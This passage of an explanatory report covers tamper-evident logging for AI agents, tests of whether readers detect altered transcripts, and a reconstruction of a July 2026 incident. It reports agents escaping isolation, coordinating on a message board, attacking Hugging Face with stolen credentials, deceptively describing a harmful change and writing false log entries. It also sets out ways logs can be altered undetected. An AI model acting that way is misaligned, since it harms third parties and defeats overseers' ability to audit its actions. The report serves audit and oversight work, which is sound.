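These verdicts are about the log, whereas Zhao's are about what the agent did. A log can be valid even if it omits an unapproved email, because the operator holds the signing key and decides what to sign. Msebenzi acknowledges that a verifier can detect changes made after signing but not "dishonesty at signing time."

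Operators must also record actions that were blocked, refused or unsuccessful, since a log of only successful actions can't show that a safeguard ever stopped anything. Another field is meant to point to the permission the agent received before it acted. In the existing software it points back to the record itself, so an auditor can't yet use it to find the approval.

Checking a log may not reveal that records were removed from its end. Removing a record from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering and breaks the hash links, but if someone removes the last three records, the rest are still numbered and linked correctly, and the verdict is "valid". The operator can add a signed closing entry with the number of records and the last hash, but this is optional, and whoever removes the last three records can remove the closing entry too.

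### What an outside witness can expose

A log anchor solves this. It is a copy of the log's length and last fingerprint, held by an outside party. In the toy hash chain for the pricing job, the third and last fingerprint was 21. Suppose the harness sends "3 entries, 21" to an outside witness that evening.

The next day, someone removes the entry about the deleted products and rebuilds the chain. The log now has two entries and ends in 20. If the forger has the signing key, every signature is valid too. But the witness still has "3 entries, 21", so the owner can tell that somebody changed the log. If the log has grown to 50 entries by the time she checks, she recalculates the chain for the first three and compares the result with 21. The witness never receives the entries, so it has no information about the shop's products or customers.

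If the harness never recorded the deletion, the anchor can't expose it. The witness stores "2 entries, 20", and the log will always match.

An entry that someone adds and removes between two anchors also leaves no trace. If the shop sends an anchor every hour on the hour, a forger has until 15:00 to remove an entry written at 14:20. Anchoring more often shortens this period, but it adds overhead and reveals more about when the agent is active. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, while getting a timestamp from an outside service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

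An anchor can also expose a company that keeps two versions of its log. Anyone with the signing key could show one version to an auditor and another to a customer, and each would pass verification on its own. If the auditor and the customer compare their versions with the same anchor, at most one of them will find a match. Msebenzi forbids operators from presenting an anchored log as attested by a third party, because the witness has no information about the actions in it.

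### Which property each mechanism supports

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what an auditor may conclude from each mechanism and on what assumptions. The working paper is conceptual and includes no tests. Its main distinctions are:

| Mechanism | What it supports | What must also be true | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored record matches the one somebody hashed earlier | The record still exists, and everyone converts it into the same bytes before hashing | That the record is true or that none are missing |
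| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Only its owner can use the key | That the signer was honest or had permission to act |
| Sequence number | The order declared by the writer | The system controls the numbering, and the auditor can detect gaps | That no other events happened in parallel |
| Log anchor | The record existed by a certain time | The auditor can check the anchor independently | Exactly when the event happened, or that the log was complete |
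| Logger in the path of an action | The event passed through the logger | Nobody can bypass the logger unnoticed | That the logger captured every relevant event |

None of these mechanisms establishes completeness. Brömme suggests estimating it with a coverage rate:

coverage = expected events found in the log / all expected events

Suppose the shop requires a log entry for every price change and every email. The pricing job should produce 41 entries, so if one is missing, coverage is 40/41, or 97.6%. The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the log, such as the task the owner set, because if she used the number of entries in the log, coverage would always be 100%.

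Even with a proper count, 100% coverage doesn't mean the log is complete. All 41 entries could be there while the agent's deletion of three products is missing, because nobody expected it to delete anything. To find an unexpected action, the owner needs a record from a system that the action passed through.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) includes such records in its proposed design. It is a draft from May, with a stated expiry of 19 November. The user's software records what she asked for and approved, the agent records its actions and any work it hands to other agents, and each outside service records the requests it receives. A shared identifier links these records, so for the pricing job it would connect the owner's request to the agent's log and to the mail service's record of the email.

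Some records cover changes in permission, such as a new approval or the withdrawal of an old one, so an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. This would help with the problem in Kasselman's draft, where a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. A separate auditing service signs the records with its own key and registers them in a public or shared log that nobody can rewrite.

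Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe roles and types of record, and give only a rough example of the data format. They let one company play several roles, and the computer that runs the agent may also record its actions. They warn that this makes collusion easier and recommend an independent recorder or registration in the shared log. Only the independent recorder would help if the agent's computer never recorded the action.

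### Sixteen frameworks and a single writer

Zhao proved that some claims can't be supported without a second writer. Dai and colleagues measured how much difference a second writer makes in practice. They first had an AI model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see how each keeps its records. The model had to quote the file and line behind each judgment.

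In all 16 frameworks, only the harness wrote any records. Thirteen had no record that met even a basic standard for audit. The other three kept a log that the harness could only add to, and one of these included a checksum that the harness calculated itself. A repeat of the check by a model from another company gave the same result for 15 frameworks and partial credit to the other. No person repeated this particular check, and the survey left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

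The researchers also found a harness that loses information even when no one tampers with the record. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection, yet the finished record looks complete. SWE-agent rejected replies for this reason, or because a tool call had an invalid setting, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

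Most records don't have such gaps. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside log and found that 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Readers who found the fault but not the alteration

In the main experiment, five coding harnesses each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, using Claude Sonnet 5. Eight tasks recreated faults from real software in small new programs, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. This produced 140 records of runs lasting up to seven minutes. Three AI models and a panel of human volunteers read the records.

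Each AI reader received the record of one run, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes. The test software had written the last two, so they didn't depend on the harness. The reader then had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the program, and decide whether anyone had altered the record.

For the last question, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed a message, changed one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added a made-up one. They improved the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, could pick out the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing. So the results apply to careful alterations, and readers might do better with clumsy ones.

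| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful for understanding what had gone wrong. Given only the final code, none of the AI readers named the fault in more than 17% of runs. But finding the fault is a different skill from detecting an alteration, and Claude, which was best at finding the fault, missed half the altered records.

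Gemini's 85% is higher, but it also flagged 42% of the clean records, so its warnings are weak evidence of tampering. Even Claude's warnings would be hard to use where tampering is rare. If 10 of 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them and about 51 of the 990 clean ones. An investigator would have to check about 56 records to find 5 alterations, and would miss the other 5.

A panel of twenty people judged the altered and clean copies. Each copy received three verdicts, and nobody saw both versions of the same record. By majority, the panel caught 19 of 41 additions, 16 of 46 omissions and 7 of 28 changed messages. A separate group of five people named the faults. The panel members were volunteers who knew the researchers, so experienced auditors might do better. But they too would have nothing to compare the record with, and a well-made alteration leaves a record that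 makes sense.

The AI readers also overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and software then identified who had written each one. Claude classed 87% of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but the software classed only 69% that way. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini 96% and 41%.

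Even the software's count was generous, because it included tool results that the harness had saved. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. A manager who asks an AI model to review an agent's log should therefore not rely on the model's opinion of how well its conclusions are supported.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues then added a second writer, a separate program that every message between the harness and the model had to pass through. It copied each message into a ledger that the harness couldn't write to. Another part of the system added a record of every process that started and every file that changed.

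Ordinary software compared the ledger with the harness's record. If a message was only in the ledger, the harness had left it out of the record. If it was only in the record, someone had invented or changed it. The software needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each harness's format, and a list of exceptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

The simplest test compared the ledger with the 28 records that had missing replies or invented sentences and had passed the harness's own hash-chain check. The comparison exposed all 28.

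When the researchers asked Claude directly whether these records were faithful, it caught all 14 invented sentences, each claiming a test run that appeared nowhere else in the record. But it called only 7 of the 14 records with missing replies unfaithful, and it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

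Harder tests used records that the comparison software had not seen before:

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the software look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading those records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The second row is better evidence because they had fixed every rule before the runs.

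They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false messages that the software would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. Another 35 reused a genuine sentence from the record, and all of them succeeded because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. After a one-line repair, each ledger entry could account for only one message in the record. The model then failed in all 50 new attempts, but the repaired software wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

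A harness can also give the model false information. In another set of runs, the harness changed any failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the false result entered the ledger as an ordinary message. The ledger's list of processes still had the failed test's *exit code*, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, and caused no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

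If the company running the agent also controls the ledger, it could falsify both records. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A company that wants to convince outsiders could let an auditor get the provider's copies directly.

The ledger also doesn't record everything. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only its exit code, and a changed result could go unnoticed. In the shop's pricing job, the ledger would contain the model's request to delete three products even if the harness left that request out of its own log. But if the harness deleted them without a request from the model, and the database ran on another company's server, the owner would still need the database's own records.

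The experiment covered only short programming runs, in a system that the researchers operated, and they also designed most of the alterations. It shows that the method can work, but not how many false alarms a company would get from agents that work for days. It also doesn't show that people benefit from reading the ledger. AI readers given the ledger along with the record were no better at naming the fault.

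### What a second writer costs

For the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, so storage roughly doubles. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log file at every step and the researchers kept every version. Sharif's records are much smaller because they contain mostly hashes. He estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year.

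It must also be impossible to bypass the second writer. Dai and colleagues blocked every connection from the harness except the one through the logging program, and gave the two writers of the ledger separate database accounts. A company that does the same has to maintain another system that its agents depend on, and decide what happens when that system fails. Msebenzi requires the operator to report any failure to record an action, but lets the operator decide whether the agent should stop. Stopping seems safer for a payment, but an agent that only reads a stock list could probably continue.

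Privacy is a harder problem. The ledger holds every message to and from the model in full. If the shop's agent reads a customer's address and passes it to the model, the address will be in the harness's log, the ledger and possibly the provider's copy. More people can then see it, and if the customer asks the shop to delete her data, the shop has to find every copy.

A ledger made only of hashes would expose less, but two hashes match only if the texts are identical. One of the five harnesses, Cline, cuts long tool results to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model and keeps the full text in its own record. The hashes of the two versions would differ even if nobody had tampered with them. If the ledger stores the text itself, a program can detect that the shorter version is the beginning of the longer one.

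A hash doesn't always hide the original data. If a record contains the hash of a customer's email address, anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Sharif therefore requires companies to treat hashed personal data as subject to customers' erasure requests.

Erasing a record normally breaks the hash chain. In Sharif's format, the company replaces the erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, time and original hash, and adds the reason for the deletion. The verifier uses the stored hash to continue checking the chain. A dishonest company could use a tombstone to hide an embarrassing record, but the tombstone would still show that a record existed and when it was made. An auditor who finds a tombstone should ask to see the customer's deletion request.

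A small business may not need to build its own ledger. The shop's bank, mail provider and model provider may already keep records that its agent can't edit. The owner should find out whether she can get copies and how long each company keeps the records, because she may not discover a wrong payment until months later.

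## Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 from agents' records

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible. While looking for another way to succeed, they reached the internet and began communicating on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and between 10 and 13 July roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories.

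Nobody had watched this happen, so both companies had to work it out from records.

### Two sets of logs and one attack

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model had powered the attack. The company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. By its account, this took hours instead of days.

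Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

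*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these actions from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox and compared them with its own platform's logs. It therefore had both the attackers' record and its own for many actions, but only for those it could recover.

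OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, when its monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Having separate records from the two companies helped, because the matching details showed that they were probably investigating the same attack.

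Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did to its systems, but not which tasks they had or why they joined the attack. That information was in the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI held.

### What three investigators had in six days

OpenAI let three outsiders read the agents' records: Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

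OpenAI had planned one visit of two days, and invited the investigators back twice:

| Visit | Transcripts they had | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These held roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | These held a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board |

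For the first set, OpenAI had searched for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which tends to find agents whose part in the attack is already understood. For the third visit, it instead supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address.

The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries. Agents could post only short texts, so they split files across hundreds or thousands of entries. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 ordinary messages and about 6,000 files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put the data together.

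The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for any further data. They also couldn't question the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what an agent had written about its reasons, but they couldn't, for example, rerun the model with a solvable task to see whether it would still join in.

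Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's container had been reset to an earlier state. Over 7% contained false tool-call entries that the agents had produced. The false entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases.

### Rebuilding the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators couldn't tell whether an agent had acted before or after another agent's message, so they estimated the timing themselves.

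They looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by asking the computer for the date. They spaced the steps between two such moments evenly in time. If an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 100 and 14:50 at step 200, they placed step 150 at 14:25.

To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so most tests were where the method works best. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The times that agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

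That is accurate enough for an account of a four-day attack, but it may not show which of two agents had an idea first if they posted it a minute apart. If the harness had stored the time with each entry, there would have been no need to work out the times afterward.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

Before relying on the transcripts, the investigators needed to know how much was missing. They could compare the transcripts with the message board, because OpenAI's package store had recorded every post separately.

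They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files. For each message, an AI agent searched all the transcripts for the action that had posted it. If the transcripts were complete, the agent should have found all 100 actions.

It found the exact action for 93. For six others, it found the agent that had probably written the message or set up a script to send it, but not the action itself. It found no author for the last one. (The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

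The search found the likely author of 99 of the 100 sampled messages, which suggests that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The surviving records cover less, an estimated 90% or slightly more, because some of those agents' transcripts have gaps or end too early. With a sample of only 100, that second share could easily be between about 86% and 97%. A separate calculation suggested that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with these estimates.

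Two of the untraced messages came from one agent whose container had been reset. The reset also returned the agent to an earlier point in its memory. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned messages that were still on the board but that it didn't remember sending.

The same method had shown that the earlier set of 285 transcripts was incomplete. During their second visit, the investigators tried to trace 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of such messages.

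The 90% figure applies only to activity on the board. An agent that never used the board would be missing from both the sample and the transcripts, so this test couldn't show that it was missing. The investigators found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less. OpenAI estimated that its copy of the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through its package store, but the investigators didn't check that figure closely.

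Agents could also have altered the board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but did not see any succeed. They consider it unlikely that agents changed the board much before it was copied, but they had no transcripts from the last few days of that period. An outside anchor taken on 13 July would have shown whether messages posted by then were later changed.

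### Readers whose work nobody could fully check

The investigators had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

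They gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of credit that OpenAI provided. These agents, which often directed other agents, searched for particular kinds of behaviour, picked out passages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The investigators now had to decide whether to rely on a second set of agents' work. They checked samples by hand, but the passages made little sense without a lot of context, and the analyses were long and their main findings were often hard to find. They write that in practice they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

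The investigators caught several mistakes in the analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The investigators also worried about bias, because the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other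 agents on the board had approved it. The investigators warn that the anecdotes in their report may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or make them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because it was helping to investigate an attack in which it was the model behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they doubt they would have detected one. Shi and DiFranzo's demand that a record state how separate the validator was from the agent applies here too. A model from another company would have been more independent, although Hugging Face's experience shows that some would have refused to analyze the material.

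The findings depend on these readers to different degrees. When an AI agent claims that an action posted a particular message, a person can check the transcript at that point. The investigators also counted messages and files with fixed search rules, which anyone with the data can run again. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from an AI model's classification of the transcripts. The weakest evidence concerns motives. An AI agent reviewed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators hadn't had time to inspect those judgments in detail.

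They believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. But nobody had enough time, and an investigation on this scale would not have happened without AI readers. A simple improvement would be to insert a few invented passages into copies of the transcripts and count how many the AI readers find. This would measure each search's miss rate, at least for the kinds of behaviour that were planted.

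### OpenAI's control over the questions and the text

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. This makes it hard to know what an independent investigator would have found without those restrictions.

The choice of period probably mattered most. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They had also agreed to leave out how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the company's own investigation, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

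Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using one, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. People had read the records, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't grasp their significance. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The investigators' report doesn't confirm this, because the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was outside their task.

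The earlier messages were on a board in Artifactory, the store from which agents fetched software packages. Heavy use by agents brought Artifactory down on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July. Wijk and colleagues write that, according to OpenAI, this erased every message on the old board. But OpenAI's report says that staff preserved the old storage on 5 July, and it gives exact times for posts going back to 12 May. The reset therefore removed the messages from the running service, but OpenAI evidently kept a record of at least some of them. The investigators saw one transcript from before the reset and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. They had only OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing from that period.

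OpenAI also restricted what the investigators could publish. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model, how often containers were reset and how large the agents' budgets were. It commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but three people's reputations depend on it being true.

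METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credit for running the AI readers.

There is still a good case for accepting such terms. The investigators began ten days after OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, while its staff were still working out what had happened. They received over a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI also raised the rate limit for the investigators' AI readers from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

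The investigators also got better access because they reported how little data they had. On 3 August, they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI kept the existing set, saying that a complete one would take much longer. The investigators warned in their revised report of 7 August that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed the low coverage and invited them back to study a much larger set. If the investigators had agreed to leave out the coverage estimate, they might have published an account based on 30% of the activity.

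An outside investigator who accepts a company's terms should therefore insist on publishing which questions were off limits and an estimate of how much of the evidence was missing. This is workable, but legal power to demand records would be better, because an investigator who had it could have followed the records back to May.

### Which records would have closed the gaps

A year before the attack, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a list of what to keep for such an investigation. Their *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies retain information of three kinds and give it to investigators on request: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The gaps at OpenAI are a fair test of that list:

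| What the investigators lacked | Item on the list | Would it have closed the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Times of single actions | Activity logs | Yes, if the harness had stored a time with every entry |
| Activity lost through resets and early cut-offs | Activity logs | Yes, if a reset couldn't also remove the latest entries |
| Messages from before 6 July | Tool information | Probably, if it included the old storage that OpenAI had preserved |
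| The main model | System access | Yes, but running it again carries a risk |
| Direct access to infrastructure | System access | Largely, although investigators would also need time to use it |
| Events outside the agreed period and questions | All three | Only if the investigators were free to request them |
| Enough time to read everything | None | No |

Access to the model is the hardest item to provide. OpenAI locked it away because it had just driven an attack on another company, and few people would want an outside team to restart it quickly. A company could keep the model encrypted and let investigators submit tests for its own staff to run in a closed environment, but the company would then control one more part of the evidence.

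The list also can't solve the problem of volume, and following it strictly would give people more to read. Better structure would help. If each message on the board had included the identifier of the run that posted it, a simple program could have traced all 63,000 messages to their authors. The investigators would have had an exact count instead of an estimate from a sample of 100, and could have used their AI readers only for questions that need judgment.

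How long companies keep records matters as much as what the records contain. OpenAI found that agents had first written a file to its package store on 20 April, three months before it connected them with the attack. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of that first file by then.

Another incident took longer to surface. A portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, was accessed without authorisation on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected the intrusion into its systems within days, and its public disclosure gave OpenAI something to compare its records with. The METR and Redwood investigation wouldn't have covered the Medicare access even with perfect records, because its official period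 began eight days after the access.

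## The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The outside investigators at OpenAI could study only the records that the company agreed to give them. From December 2027, the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will require some companies to keep logs of their AI systems' work and to cooperate when an authority investigates. The duties fall on the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

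### When an agent counts as high-risk

The logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, remote biometric identification and the administration of justice. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product.

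An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. The shop's pricing agent, the coding agent that fixed the discount bug and the agent that looked up the battery warranty are not high-risk, so these articles don't require their owners to keep logs.

Some recruitment tools fall outside the rules. Annex III covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates, but the law firm Ropes & Gray advises that tools for tasks such as drafting job adverts are generally not high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but the Commission rules out this exemption for a system whose recommendations affect which candidates reach employers. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, warns that an American or British company may also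 have to comply if it uses such a tool to assess candidates in the EU.

If a manager asks a general office agent to rank CVs, the employer may have turned it into a high-risk system and become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the original provider to help in such cases with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then be responsible for logs that the original provider never designed the agent to produce.

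### The new dates and the missing standards

The same regulation postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The logging duty may shrink for some products, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already gives equal protection.

A system that is already on the market when the duties start stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If the provider sold one unit before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. An employer could therefore buy a screening agent in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs, if that agent first went on sale in November 2027. Providers often replace the language model inside an agent, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities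 must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed.

The European Union gives late standards as one reason for the delay. Two standards are meant to fill in the details of logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. In a September 2026 survey of current guidance, Zhao describes standards bodies as still drafting their guidance on logging. Following a European standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only after the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, so a provider that follows a draft can't yet rely on it as proof.

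### What the articles require

The record-keeping rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* is short. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
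- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Article 12 sets no further requirements for most systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and advises companies to decide based on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database. These systems must be able to record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The minimum record doesn't include images that led to no match, so if the system fails to recognise somebody, an investigator may be unable to examine the error.

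*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Both rules apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

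Human oversight has its own article. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
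- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. But an overseer who can do all five things may still approve everything without reading it, and even people who check AI work carefully miss many errors. Article 14 doesn't require a record of what the overseer looked at or decided. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that companies record and analyse every override. This would show how often a reviewer disagrees with the system, though a reviewer may never disagree because the system works well.

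### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose that in January 2028 an employer receives 300 applications for a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence. The employer uses an agent that a software company began selling that month, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply. The agent scores each application from 0 to 100 and gives a recruiter the 20 with the highest scores. She approves the list, and the agent emails rejections to the other 280 applicants.

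One rejected applicant listed her forklift licence on the second page of her scanned CV, but the agent's software read only the first page, and the agent gave her 35 points.

Article 12 names no events for a system like this, so the employer and the software company have to derive them from the three purposes. A reasonable reading would be:

| Purpose | Events to record |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks and modifications | Files the agent couldn't read in full; errors; changes to the model or the scoring instructions |
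| Monitoring by the provider | The version in use; the start and end of each run; the score for each application |
| Monitoring by the employer | The recommendation for each applicant; any occasion when the recruiter overrode or stopped the agent |

The most useful log entry here would be "read page 1 of 2". The employer could use it to find the cause of the rejection and every other applicant whose second page the agent missed. But a provider might decide that scores and error messages are enough. If the software stopped after one page without reporting an error, the log would contain only the 35 points, and the provider could still argue that it had complied.

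Several other records would help settle the dispute, and the articles on logging and oversight name none of them for recruitment:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The text that the agent passed to the language model | Whether the model received the line about the licence |
| The scoring criteria in force, and who approved them | Whether a licence counted, and for how much |
| The recruiter's name, what she saw and what she checked | Whether anybody looked at the rejected applications |
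| The application website's own copy of the CV | Whether the licence was there when the applicant applied |

Article 12 requires part of the third record for biometric systems, which must be able to identify the people who verified a match. The fourth record would come from a second writer if the agent can't change the website's files.

### Who could check the rejection

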